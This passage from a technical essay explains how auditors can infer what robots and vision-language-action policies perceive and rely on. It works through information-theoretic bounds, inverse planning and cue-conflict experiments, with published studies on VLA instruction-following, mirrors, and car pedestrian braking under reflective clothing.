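Keeping $k$ at zero requires $v = -d$, but a person told to mirror the other pen would also move this way. The researchers fitted a computer model designed only to hold the knot in one place, and its pen movements correlated at 0.98 with the real ones. A model that mirrored the other pen would presumably fit about as well, since it would make nearly the same movements. The experimenters know which description is right because they know what instruction was given, but an auditor has no such instruction to look up for the warehouse robot.

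The fitted model matched the person's behaviour best when it held the knot 32 pixels to the left of the dot instead of directly over it, which cut its error from 7% to 3% of the range of movement. Willett and colleagues attribute the offset to parallax, as the knot looked centred from where the person stood. So a precise recording can show how far where a system sees an object differs from where the object is, but only if one already knows which quantity the system is holding steady, and finding that quantity takes deliberate disturbances.

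### Watching a robot behind a curtain

People also have to guess what robots can sense. In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) ran four experiments with 155 participants, who watched videos of the humanoid robot Pepper. An experimenter put a ball into one of two containers, drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other container. The robot then had to point to the ball. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at before the robot moved, to indicate where they expected it to point.

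When the curtain was opaque to humans, 11 of 13 usable glances went to the arm on the side where the ball had been before the curtain closed. The participants evidently assumed that the robot couldn't see through the curtain either. When the curtain was transparent, the glances split four to six, so the participants showed no clear expectation. In another version the containers made distinctive noises, and all eight usable glances went to the same arm. Thellman and Ziemke take this to mean that the participants thought the robot had heard the ball move, but they contradict themselves about which arm would show this, so the result is hard to use.

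In the third experiment, participants saw a robot that pointed correctly despite the opaque curtain, or incorrectly despite the transparent one. They predicted its choice correctly in 26% of usable glances on the first trial, 64% on the second, and about 70% to 75% on later trials. In the fourth experiment, correct predictions rose from 44% to 63% with a written description of the robot's abilities, but with so few glances the difference could easily be chance. Only the trial with the opaque curtain showed a clear gain.

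The robot in the videos had no working vision. Participants who got better at predicting its behaviour may have come to believe that it could see through curtains, or they may only have noticed that it always pointed to the right container. Similarly, the operators of the warehouse robot can probably predict when it will slow down, but they may be wrong about what it perceives, or may only have noticed a pattern in its behaviour.

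### A lower limit on what reached the sensors

Statistics can replace the observer's impression with a number. Let $X$ be whether a person is in the aisle, $S$ everything the robot's sensors have registered up to the moment it acts, and $A$ the action. If the person can affect the action only through the sensors, then $X$ adds nothing about $A$ for someone who already knows $S$, so $I(X;A \mid S) = 0$. One can split the information that $S$ and $A$ together carry about $X$ in two ways:

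$$I(X;S) + I(X;A \mid S) = I(X;A) + I(X;S \mid A)$$

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right is never negative, which leaves

$$I(X;A) \le I(X;S)$$

Information theorists call this the *data processing inequality*. The action can't carry more information about the person than the sensors received, so behaviour gives a lower limit on that amount.

Suppose that the auditor of the invented robot arranges 200 runs and sends a person into the aisle in 100 of them, in random order. The robot slows down in 90 of the runs with a person and in 10 of the runs without. It slows in half of all the runs, so the entropy of the action is 1 bit. Once we know whether a person was there, the remaining entropy is

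$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

The action therefore carries about $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits of information about the person, out of a maximum of 1 bit for a fifty-fifty event. Leaving aside sampling error, at least 0.53 bits must have reached the sensors.

Sending people in at random is a mild intervention, and the calculation is much less reliable without it. In ordinary logs, workers may wait for the robot to slow down before they cross in front of it, so the robot would tend to drive slowly around people even if it were blind. A timer that slows the robot at every shift change would have a similar effect. An auditor who has only logs must argue that people came and went for reasons unrelated to what the robot was doing. Even in a randomised trial, the inequality fails if a human supervisor watches the aisle and slows the robot by remote control, because information about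 people then affects the robot without passing through its sensors.

The figure also doesn't distinguish people from vests, any more than the training data did. Let $U$ be whether a vest is in view. If everyone in the trial wears a vest and no vest hangs on a hook, $U$ equals $X$ in every run, so

$$I(U;A) = I(X;A) \approx 0.53$$

A robot that follows only vests could produce the same 90 and 10, and 20,000 more runs of the same kind would not show that it was doing so.

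The figure also doesn't show that the robot is safe. A robot that slowed in 10 runs with a person and 90 without, and so usually drove on towards people, would also score 0.53 bits. A robot that slowed equally often in both cases would score zero, even if its camera recorded every person perfectly. This could happen, for instance, if its threshold for braking were too high. The auditor can sometimes raise the lower limit by recording more than whether the robot slowed. If the robot steers slightly away from people when it doesn't brake, its path carries information that a count of slowdowns omits.

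### Using the variation that is already there

Cues that usually appear together sometimes appear separately in ordinary work. The warehouse log might include ten encounters in a year with visitors who weren't wearing vests. Suppose the robot fails to slow in one in ten encounters with staff. If it treated visitors the same way, and the encounters were independent, the chance of it failing to slow all ten times would be one in ten billion. Ten failures would therefore be strong evidence that something about the visitors affects whether it slows. Ten slowdowns would be less informative than they seem, because visitors seldom walk through a warehouse alone, and the robot may have slowed for an accompanying employee in a vest.

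Where there is more variation, regression can help separate the candidates. One example is a neural network that steers a mouse through mazes containing a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. An earlier analysis found four properties of a maze that seemed to predict which it would do. A follow-up, *Behavioral statistics for a maze-solving agent*, tested whether all four were real influences. It found strong evidence for two: the number of steps to the cheese from the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, and the straight-line distance between that square and the cheese. It found weak evidence for the distance between the cheese and the corner, and the fourth property's apparent influence was a statistical artefact.

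An artefact like this can arise when the candidate causes are correlated with one another. Statisticians measure the problem with the *variance inflation factor*,

$$\mathrm{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R^2}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of one candidate's variation that the other candidates account for. A high value means that the regression can't estimate that candidate's own effect precisely, and many analysts treat anything above 4 as a warning. For the number of steps to the cheese it was 4.64, so the other two surviving properties accounted for about 78% of its variation. In a warehouse where everybody wears a vest, $R^2$ between vests and bodies is 1. The factor is then infinite and the regression has no answer to give.

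The maze results also don't show how distance affects the mouse's behaviour. A distant piece of cheese might produce a weaker signal in the network, or the signal might be just as strong but have less influence on where the mouse goes. Psychologists would call the first a difference in belief and the second a difference in desire, and they have developed methods for estimating both from actions.

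### Working backwards from actions to beliefs

The basic idea is *inverse planning*. A planner takes a belief about the world and a goal and works out what to do, and inverse planning runs this backwards. It relies on what *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (2022) calls the principle of rational action, that an agent's actions follow from its beliefs and goals. If $b$ is a possible belief, $g$ a possible goal and $a$ the observed actions, Bayes' rule gives

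$$P(b, g \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, g)\,P(b, g)$$

The first term on the right is the probability that an agent with that belief and goal would take the observed actions, and the second is the probability of that belief and goal together before seeing the actions.

The psychologist Chris Baker and his colleagues used food trucks to illustrate how an observer can infer a desire and a mistaken belief together from the way someone moves. A hungry student walks past a Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck there and comes back to the Korean one. Anyone watching can work out that the student was hoping for a third truck and thought it might be round the corner, because no other combination of desire and belief makes much sense of the walk.

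Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, extended the idea to agents that plan far ahead in a world they see only partly. An agent's "belief" here is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world, which it updates with each observation. The method has five steps.

1. Choose trial values for what the agent assumes about its world, what it gains from rewards and what its actions cost it.
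2. From the recorded observations, calculate how the beliefs of such an agent would change over time.
3. Calculate what the agent should do given each belief. The researchers allow for some error by making the probability of an action proportional to $e^{Q(b,a)/\tau}$, where $Q(b,a)$ is the long-run reward the agent expects from action $a$ when its belief is $b$, and $\tau$ sets how often it errs.
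4. Compare this with the actions in the recording and calculate how probable they were.
5. Adjust the trial values to make the recorded actions more probable, and repeat until there is no further improvement.

Xaq Pitkow explains in an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, that his team builds a family of artificial agents, each of which would behave optimally in a different world. They then look for the agent whose behaviour best matches the animal's.

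Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal whose beliefs they knew. It moved between two boxes in which food appeared and disappeared at random, while a coloured light on each box gave an ambiguous hint. The animal had wrong assumptions, such as a 0.2 chance per time step of food appearing in the first box when the real chance was 0.15. After 5,000 time steps, the beliefs the method inferred from moment to moment correlated strongly with the animal's real ones.

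The inferred assumptions were less accurate. The fitted model overstated how often the simulated animal expected food to appear and understated how often it expected food to vanish. A higher penalty for pressing the button that opened a box offset these errors, and a second simulated animal run with the fitted values behaved much like the first. The researchers expect more data to shrink the error, but the example shows that an error in the inferred penalty can mask an error in the inferred beliefs.

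An auditor has an advantage over a neuroscientist because a robot can log everything its sensors register. The method in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) allows for cases where the experimenter sees only part of the agent's sensory input, or none of it, as is usual with animals. In a seminar abstract, Pitkow reports also using the method on a neural network trained to forage, then finding the inferred beliefs in the network's internal activity.

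The greater difficulty with the warehouse robot is that the method assumes rationality. The robot learned by copying its operators, so it may not choose actions by weighing their consequences. The method would still return the rational agent whose behaviour best matches the robot's. If the robot ignored visitors without vests, that agent might assign zero probability to such visitors being present, or no penalty to hitting them.

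### Inferring what other agents can see

Wu and colleagues wrote their model of the agent by hand. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network to form such models from examples. They first trained several kinds of agents to collect objects in mazes of 11 by 11 squares. Some agents were blind and received only their own previous action and reward. Others saw the 5 by 5 squares around them, and only some of these had a memory. The observing network received recordings of one agent in several mazes, compressed them into a short list of numbers and used these to predict what that agent would do in a new maze. It had no information about which kind of agent this was.

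The researchers tested the predictive model on 120 agents that were not in its training data. It predicted that blind agents would keep going until they hit a wall, that sighted agents without memory would take whatever objects were near, and that sighted agents with memory would explore. It also sorted the sighted agents without memory into two groups. The researchers could not explain this split until they compared the predictions and found that one group kept to the left-hand wall and the other to the right-hand wall. An auditor could use a result like this to find cues missing from a list of those an agent might use.

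In another experiment, the agents had windows of different sizes, and objects occasionally swapped places. An agent's next move often changed if the swap happened inside its window and never if it happened outside. The network learned this pattern only approximately, and predicted some reaction to swaps that were too far away for the agent to see. Blind agents and agents with a 3-by-3 window were easy to tell apart from their behaviour. Agents with 7-by-7 and 9-by-9 windows were not, because their past behaviour differed little. Similarly, in a warehouse where racks hide everything more than 7 metres away, a robot that could detect people at 8 metres would behave exactly like one that could detect them at 12 until somebody moved the racks.

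In principle, an auditor could use this approach on the vest problem by training some simulated robots to follow vests and others to follow bodies or legs, and then training a network to recognise each kind. But the network would need recordings in which the kinds behave differently, and it would misclassify a robot that relied on a cue that none of the simulated robots used. The published experiments also posed a much easier problem than a warehouse would. The observing network had a full view of each maze, and it needed correct answers during training to learn to predict the agents' beliefs. The agents supplied those answers through an extra output. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that this part of the method would scale up in its present form.

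### Different beliefs and goals behind the same action

A small calculation shows why beliefs and costs are so hard to separate. Suppose that the warehouse robot does weigh costs after all. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to somebody being in the aisle, $C$ the cost it assigns to a collision and $c$ the cost of slowing down. With some random error $\tau$, the probability that it slows is

$$P(\text{slow}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(pC - c)/\tau}}$$

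Here $p$ and $C$ appear only as a product. With $c = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, a robot with $p = 0.5$ and $C = 4$ slows about 88% of the time. So does a robot with $p = 0.1$ and $C = 20$, which assigns a much lower probability to the person's presence and a much higher cost to hitting them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the more general result that an agent's behaviour alone doesn't determine its goals. They split an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents its goals, and a planner $f$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, so that $f(R) = \pi$. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces $\pi$ regardless of the reward. More observation can't remove this ambiguity, since the result holds even for an observer who knows what the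 agent would do in every situation.

An obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work either. For any sensible planner $f$, define a perverse one by $(-f)(R) = f(-R)$. Then

$$(-f)(-R) = f(R) = \pi$$

An agent that wants the opposite of what we think and always plans in the worst possible way behaves the same as one that wants what we think and plans as well as possible, and it is almost as simple to describe. Another simple explanation is that the agent has no goals and just follows its policy. This may be the most accurate description of a policy trained to copy its operators' movements, though it seems absurd for humans.

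Despite the theorem, an auditor can still establish that a robot tracks people. Whether the robot's speed depends on people is a fact about its policy, regardless of the beliefs and goals the auditor attributes to it. Distinguishing beliefs from goals matters more after a failure. If the robot failed to slow down for a visitor because it didn't detect her, it needs better sensors or different training data. If it detected her but gave too little weight to avoiding a collision, the developers need to change what they reward.

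To make the distinction, the auditor has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* to the recorded actions. These are assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For a machine trained by rewards, the developers have a record of the reward function, which suggests a value for $C$. But the game-playing agent that ran past its coin showed that training doesn't guarantee that the policy pursues that reward.

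Alternatively, the auditor could start with a scene in which the robot can hardly be uncertain, such as an employee in a vest standing two metres away in good light. The auditor can then reasonably set $p$ close to 1 and work out $C$ from how reliably the robot slows. With $C$ fixed, a failure to slow for a visitor implies a low $p$. This inference assumes that the robot assigns the same cost to hitting a visitor as to hitting an employee, and nothing in the recordings supports that assumption. Records of the robot's internal signals could provide independent evidence.

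### Looking before acting

Some robots can turn a camera or their body to get a better view, and these movements are evidence of what information they still need. *What is value*, a paper on perception and reward, treats eye movements as experiments that test a belief. Like an experiment, a look is worth taking only if the result could change what happens next.

The two robots from the previous calculation show how useful this can be. Suppose that a look into the aisle always settles whether somebody is there, and that slowing always prevents a collision. Without looking, a robot has to accept the smaller of two expected costs, $pC$ for driving on or $c$ for slowing. With a look, it slows only when somebody is there, at an average cost of $pc$. The look therefore saves

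$$\min(pC, c) - pc$$

The saving is 0.5 for the robot with $p = 0.5$ and $C = 4$, and 0.9 for the robot with $p = 0.1$ and $C = 20$. If turning the camera loses time worth 0.7, only the second robot should turn it, although both brake equally often when they can't look. A rational robot that was certain either way would never give up time to look, because the saving is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1.

This again assumes that the robot moves its camera to get information. A robot that learned from human operators may turn its camera at every junction because they did, without using the images. Auditors can partly check this in the recordings. If the robot slows after turning its camera towards somebody in a side aisle, but not after turning it towards an empty one, it probably used the images. If it drives on at the same speed in both cases, it may only be copying the operators' movement.

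The absence of a look is even weaker evidence of what a system perceives. Thellman and Ziemke obtained a usable glance in only about 38% of cases, but many of the participants who gave none presumably also had some idea of where the robot would point. A robot with a wide-angle camera may also see a whole junction without turning any part of itself.

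## Separating cues by removing them and setting them against each other

The invented warehouse's records hardly ever show a person without a vest or a vest without a person, so the auditor has to create these cases. The auditor can remove a cue and see whether the behaviour continues, or set up a *cue conflict*, a test scene in which two cues that normally agree call for different actions.

Some changes both remove a cue and set cues against each other. Taking off an employee's vest does this, because the two explanations then predict different speeds. Deleting a robot arm's written instruction only removes a cue, since a blank instruction doesn't call for any particular movement. If the robot then fails, the failure may show only that the change disrupted its behaviour, whereas a failure when cues conflict can show which cue the robot followed.

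### Designing the test

1. Choose two rival explanations from the list of cues, starting with rivals that would get somebody hurt if they were true.
2. Build scenes in which the rivals predict different actions. If each of two cues can be present or absent, there are four combinations, and two of them are conflicts.
3. Hold everything else fixed. The robot should start from the same place at the same speed, and the scenes should come in random order so that a fading battery or the afternoon sun doesn't favour one of them.
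4. Choose a *readout*, the quantity to record in each run. It should show where the system was heading as well as whether it succeeded.
5. Add a control scene that has the side effects of the change without the change itself.

In the invented warehouse, the auditor marks a spot in an aisle and sends the robot towards it 50 times in each of four scenes: an employee standing still on the mark in a vest, an employee standing there in ordinary clothes, a vest hanging on a stand, and an empty aisle. A supervisor holds a remote stop button, but the auditor counts a run as slowing only if the policy itself commanded a lower speed. These are the invented results.

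| | Person | No person |
|---|---|---|
| Vest | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 (vest on a stand) |
| No vest | 14 of 50 | 1 of 50 (empty aisle) |

To find the average effect of the vest, the auditor compares the two rows, once with a person and once without, and takes the mean of the differences:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1.00 - 0.28) + (0.92 - 0.02)\right] = 0.81$$

Comparing the columns in the same way gives the average effect of the person:

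$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1.00 - 0.92) + (0.28 - 0.02)\right] = 0.17$$

So the vest affects the robot's speed far more than the person does. The two conflict scenes show this more directly. In 82 of their 100 runs, the robot acted as it would if it followed only vests.

The person also has some effect. The robot slowed 14 times for an employee without a vest and only once in an empty aisle, so it responds to something else about people, perhaps their legs in the laser data. Without a vest in view, the person raised the rate of slowing by 0.26. The average understates this effect because, with a vest in view, the robot already slowed 92% of the time, and the person could raise the rate by at most 0.08.

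The robot failed to slow for a person without a vest in 36 of 50 runs, which matters more for safety than either average. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be more than ten percentage points higher or lower, but any rate in that range would be unacceptable.

The scene with the vest on a stand adds a stand to the aisle as well as a vest, so the robot might have slowed because something was blocking its path. The auditor therefore also needs runs with a bare stand. If the robot slowed in 40 out of 50 of those runs, the vest would explain few of the 46 slowdowns with the vest on the stand, but if it slowed in only two, the vest would explain nearly all of them.

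### Changing a robot's instructions

VLAs suit such tests because an experimenter can change the written instruction without changing the scene. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on three models trained on LIBERO, the simulated robot-arm tasks: π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with an improved training recipe. With their usual instructions, all three models succeeded in at least 94% of runs on average. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.1% of runs, π0.5 in 51.7% and π0 in 18.5%.

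An arm that completes the right task without an instruction must be getting the task from something else, most likely the image. But in one group of LIBERO tasks, several tasks share the same scene. In that group, every model succeeded in at least 95.8% of runs with an instruction, but in no more than 10.2% without one. Since the scene is the same, the models must be using the instruction to tell the tasks apart. They can therefore use language, and do so when the image doesn't show which task to do, as one would expect from the earlier argument about training data.

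Fang and colleagues then built a conflict test, LIBERO-CF. It keeps LIBERO's scenes but gives the models instructions for other tasks that are possible there, such as picking up an object that was only part of the background in training. Each model attempted each of 50 tasks 50 times. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction and whether the arm completed the instructed task. They also recorded the same two outcomes for the task the model had learned in that scene.

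| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the instructed task | Touched the familiar object | Completed the familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

In more than three-quarters of runs, OpenVLA-OFT competently carried out a task it had not been asked to do. The other two models touched the object named in the instruction in about 30% of runs, so the instruction influenced them more than their success rates suggest. Touching an object is a rough measure, because a gripper can brush against one object on its way to another, and a single run can count for both.

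In a further test, the researchers removed the familiar object from the scene. Averaged over the three models, contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% of runs, and success doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. Fang and colleagues conclude that familiar objects attract the arm. This is plausible, but removing an object also leaves fewer obstacles and fewer things to reach for. An arm that reached for anything left on the table, regardless of its instruction, would also touch the named object more often. Removing an unrelated object of about the same size would be a useful control. One could also name each remaining object in turn and check whether the arm changes its target.

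### Success rates that hide the target

In one of Fang and colleagues' experiments on a real robot, three identical cups stood in different positions. The researchers had trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one demonstration for each of the others. When they asked for the left cup, the arm succeeded in only one run out of ten and picked up the middle cup in eight, so it mostly failed by choosing the wrong cup rather than by grasping badly. When they asked for a Sprite that stood beside a Coke and a Fanta, the arm reached for the Sprite every time but secured it in only six runs out of ten. The arm therefore needs more varied training data to choose the right cup and a better grasp to pick up the Sprite reliably.

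In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on two simulated tasks with bowls in different places, each with its own camera position. They then swapped the camera positions, so that the camera position matched one task and the instruction named the other. π0 succeeded in 0% of these runs and a smaller model, SmolVLA, in 10%, so judged on success alone, both failed. The researchers also recorded which bowl the gripper was nearer to when it first closed. It was the wrong bowl in 99% of π0's runs and in none of SmolVLA's. SmolVLA evidently wasn't following the camera position, so its failures must have had some other cause, perhaps difficulty in working from an unusual viewpoint.

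Both models had learned from the same recordings, so the training data alone didn't determine which of them took the shortcut.

Gerigk and colleagues also show that cues can act together. They taught a real two-armed robot to move a purple cup to the left and a green cup to the right, then gave it instructions that contradicted the colours. A variant of SmolVLA followed the colour in 17.5% of runs. In a second version of the training, a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup was purple. When colour and towel both contradicted the instruction, the same kind of model followed these cues in every run. An auditor who tested only the cup's colour would have greatly underestimated the problem. The second test doesn't show whether the towel would have been enough without the colour; an auditor would have to vary the towel alone to find out.

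### Failures caused by an unfamiliar input

A robot may fail after losing a cue even if it didn't rely on that cue to choose its actions. If a policy received an instruction in every training example, it may behave erratically when the instruction is blank simply because it never saw a blank one in training. But if the robot keeps succeeding without the cue, as OpenVLA-OFT often did, it clearly didn't need it.

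π0's results suggest that the problem is real. On the LIBERO tasks that differ in which object the arm should pick up, deleting the instruction reduced π0's success from 98.8% to 26.8%. This looks like heavy reliance on the instruction. But when the instruction named a different object in the same kind of scene, the gripper touched that object in only 6.0% of runs and the familiar one in 59.4%. The blank instruction had probably disrupted something other than the choice of object.

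A better test replaces the cue with a familiar value that indicates a different action. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) did this with images in *LA4VLA*. They trained a small VLA on short movements in a stated direction, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. They then changed the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's body state fixed, and measured how often the predicted movement went in the instructed direction. Guessing between two opposite directions would score 0.5.

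| Image | Share of 100 cases in the instructed direction |
|---|---|
| The one that belonged to the instruction | 0.98 |
| None | 0.63 |
| Another image from the same scene | 0.66 |
| An image from a movement in the opposite direction | 0.35 |

The fall to 0.63 without an image is ambiguous, because the model may just have been disoriented. The score of 0.35 is much more informative, because disorientation alone would bring the score towards 0.5 but not well below it. The opposing image must therefore have pulled the movement in its direction. The substituted image also didn't match the robot's body state, and that mismatch is itself unfamiliar to the model. The third row partly controls for this, since its images didn't belong with the instruction either and the score stayed at 0.66.

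Another remedy is to train a second model that never receives the cue, so that its absence is normal. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a VLA on LIBERO without instructions. It succeeded in 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of runs on three groups of tasks, but in only 9.8% on the group in which several tasks share the same scene. Images are therefore nearly sufficient in the first three groups, and unfamiliar input can't explain the failures in the fourth. But a model that received instructions in training might still use them even where images are nearly sufficient, so this method can't replace a test of the robot under audit.

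The vest test also partly answers the objection. The invented robot had never met an employee without a vest or a vest without an employee, so both conflict scenes were unfamiliar to it. A policy that slowed for anything unfamiliar would have slowed in both scenes, and one that carried on regardless would have slowed in neither. The robot slowed 46 times for the vest without an employee and 14 times for the employee without a vest, a difference that neither policy explains. An auditor with access to the model's internals can also leave the scene unchanged and block the pathway that carries the cue.

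### Separating reflections from obstacles

A mirror separates the appearance of an object from the presence of an object that a robot can pick up, which nearly always occur together. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used mirrors to test five systems in simulation on eight tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding clothes. Four were ordinary robot policies, and the fifth was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which looked at camera images and chose movements through a software tool.

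Each system worked with no mirror, with one upright mirror, with two upright mirrors at right angles, and on a mirrored tabletop. The researchers used the same starting arrangements in all four conditions so that none had easier arrangements than the others. Without mirrors, the systems succeeded in 60.8% to 72.5% of runs. With mirrors, the success rate fell by an average of 10.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and by 40.6 to 56.7 points for the other four.

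An upright mirror adds reflections and also puts a solid object on the table. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the upright-mirror tests for two of the policies, WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5, with non-reflective panels of the same size in the same places. Readers can calculate from the published counts how many of the 120 runs succeeded in each case.

| Policy | Number of mirrors or panels | Nothing added | Panels | Mirrors |
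|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | One | 81 | 31 | 26 |
| WALL-OSS | Two | 81 | 41 | 18 |
| Awomo-0.5 | One | 73 | 28 | 19 |
| Awomo-0.5 | Two | 73 | 47 | 8 |

WALL-OSS lost 55 successes with a single mirror and 50 with a plain panel, so nearly all of the drop would have happened without any reflection. Reflections mattered more with two mirrors, and for Awomo-0.5 they account for 39 of the 65 lost successes. The percentages for upright mirrors therefore greatly overstate how badly reflections alone affect these two policies.

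Liu and colleagues stress a different result, from runs that succeeded both with nothing added and with the panels but failed with the mirrors. In at least half of these failures, the robot touched neither the mirror nor the panel. This is good evidence that reflections cause some failures without a collision, but each comparison had only 8 to 34 such failures.

Even a plain panel is both an unfamiliar sight and a physical obstacle. In simulation, an experimenter can separate these completely. Liu and colleagues placed a T-shaped block against a mirror so that the block and its reflection looked like one larger shape, and tested whether a policy called VPP2 could push the block away. In two of the three arrangements, it failed in all five runs. Covering the join with a dull patch didn't help, which suggests that the policy wasn't failing because it took the combined shape for a single object.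 When the researchers let the robot's arm pass through the mirror but left the image unchanged, the policy succeeded in all five runs of both arrangements, which showed that the mirror had been blocking the arm.

The mirrored tabletop has the same shape and position as the ordinary one, so it needs no control for obstruction. On three tasks, it reduced VPP2's success from 97.8% to 4.4%. In 43 of the 45 runs, the gripper closed and lifted with nothing inside it, which never happened on the ordinary table. The policy was evidently misjudging where the objects were. Testing a table with a new but dull finish would show how much of the error was due to reflections and how much to an unfamiliar surface.

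The effect also appears on a real robot arm, where π0.5 succeeded in 77.5% of runs on an ordinary table, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop.

### Scenes that nobody could solve

A change to a scene can make the task impossible, and failure then shows nothing about perception. In one task of the mirror benchmark, the robot had to cover coloured blocks with cups and then uncover them in a given order. Without a mirror, all four ordinary policies succeeded in every run. With a single mirror, none of the five systems succeeded in 65 runs. With two mirrors, VPP2 and GPT-6 Astra succeeded a few times, so reflections alone don't make the task impossible. The single mirror may have stood where the arms needed to go. Liu and colleagues had moved the mirrors back by 5 cm to make room, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a free path.

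One remedy is to have a person attempt the task in the changed scene by controlling the robot remotely, and to keep the scene only if the person succeeds. A success by any other system also shows that the task is possible. On the LIBERO-CF tasks that name a different object, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT never succeeded, but π0.5 did in 5.8% of runs, so at least some of those tasks were possible.

The warehouse test needs the same check. If the auditor has a visitor step out within the hypothetical robot's stopping distance, the robot will hit the visitor however well it detects people. A collision would then be no evidence about the effect of vests, although the robot's speed just before impact might still show whether it had begun to react.

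### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

Car safety testers have used the same method on cars sold to the public. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates cars, drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing their path in the dark. The dummy wore black clothes, the same black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, a reflective jacket with black trousers, or white clothes. The testers also varied the street lighting. They measured the average reduction in speed, which distinguishes a car that braked too late from one that didn't brake at all. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives these figures for two of the cars with their headlights on low beam.

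| Car | Street lighting | Black | Black with strips | Reflective jacket | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 0% | 53% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 0% | 62% | 32% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped without hitting the dummy in every run except one, in which it slowed by more than 80%. Its results show that the strips didn't make a person impossible to detect or leave too little time to brake.

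The comparison between plain black clothes and black clothes with strips is the cleanest, because the strips are the only difference. In the brightest lighting, they reduced the Mazda's slowing from 84% to nothing. Without street lighting, the Honda didn't slow for any of the outfits, so those results can't show whether clothing affects its braking. A test of whether a cue makes a system perform worse needs a starting condition in which the system works.

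The Mazda's results also show why an auditor shouldn't average over conditions too soon. Compared with black clothes, the reflective jacket increased the car's slowing by 23 and 27 percentage points in the two darker conditions, and decreased it by 22 points in the brightest. The average over all three is an increase of about 9 points, which would make the jacket look slightly helpful in every condition.

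IIHS doesn't know why the strips had this effect. David Kidd, who ran the study, notes that moving strips help human drivers recognise a walking person, but thinks they "probably confounded" the cars' sensors. The tests can't separate the effect of the strips' brightness from that of their movement. It would help to test a dummy with dull strips in the same pattern and a stationary dummy with reflective strips in the road.

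The hypothetical warehouse robot misses people who aren't wearing reflective clothing, while the Honda and the Mazda missed a dummy that was wearing it. In both cases the ordinary test would have hidden the problem, because everyone in it was dressed alike. The dummies in the standard IIHS pedestrian test wore black shirts and blue trousers at the time of the clothing study. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the night-time version of that test.

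The cars in the study are now several years old. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) lists the 2026 Mazda CX-5 as a winner of the institute's top award, which requires a good rating in the standard pedestrian test. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, the test consists of runs at 12 to 37 mph in which a child dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles in daylight, or an adult dummy crosses or walks along a dark road. If the dummies still wear the same clothes, a good rating is little evidence that the car will brake for a road worker in reflective strips.

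## Disturbing the system to find what it holds steady

In the vest test, the auditor arranged a scene and recorded whether the robot slowed down. Some behaviour doesn't divide into such clear responses. A robot that follows a worker along an aisle adjusts its speed all the time, and in doing so may be keeping some quantity, such as its distance from the worker, nearly constant despite disturbances. Engineers call such a quantity a *controlled variable*. An auditor who identifies it learns what the robot uses to guide itself, but the variable can look irrelevant in recordings of ordinary work.

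### A cause that hardly correlates with its effect

In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, the control engineer William Powers (1978) gave people a handle that moved a short bar up and down a screen, and asked them to keep the bar level with a row of dots. A computer also disturbed the bar's position by a slowly changing random amount. When practised participants did the task, the bar typically strayed by about 2% of full scale. The handle's position correlated above 0.99 with the computer's disturbance, but usually below 0.1 with the bar's position. The participants could sense the disturbance only through the bar, yet someone who had only these figures might conclude that they responded to the disturbance and ignored the bar.

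Two equations explain most of this:

$$q = o + d, \qquad o = G(r - q)$$

The bar's position $q$ is the sum of the handle's effect $o$ and the disturbance $d$. The handle's effect is proportional to the difference between $q$ and the position $r$ that the person wants, and the *gain* $G$ sets how strongly the person reacts to that difference. If we measure positions from the desired one, so that $r = 0$, the solution is

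$$q = \frac{d}{1+G}, \qquad o = -\frac{G}{1+G}\,d$$

Powers estimated a gain of at least 30 for most practised participants. With a gain of 30, a disturbance that would have moved the bar by 31 mm moves it by only 1 mm, because the handle cancels the other 30.

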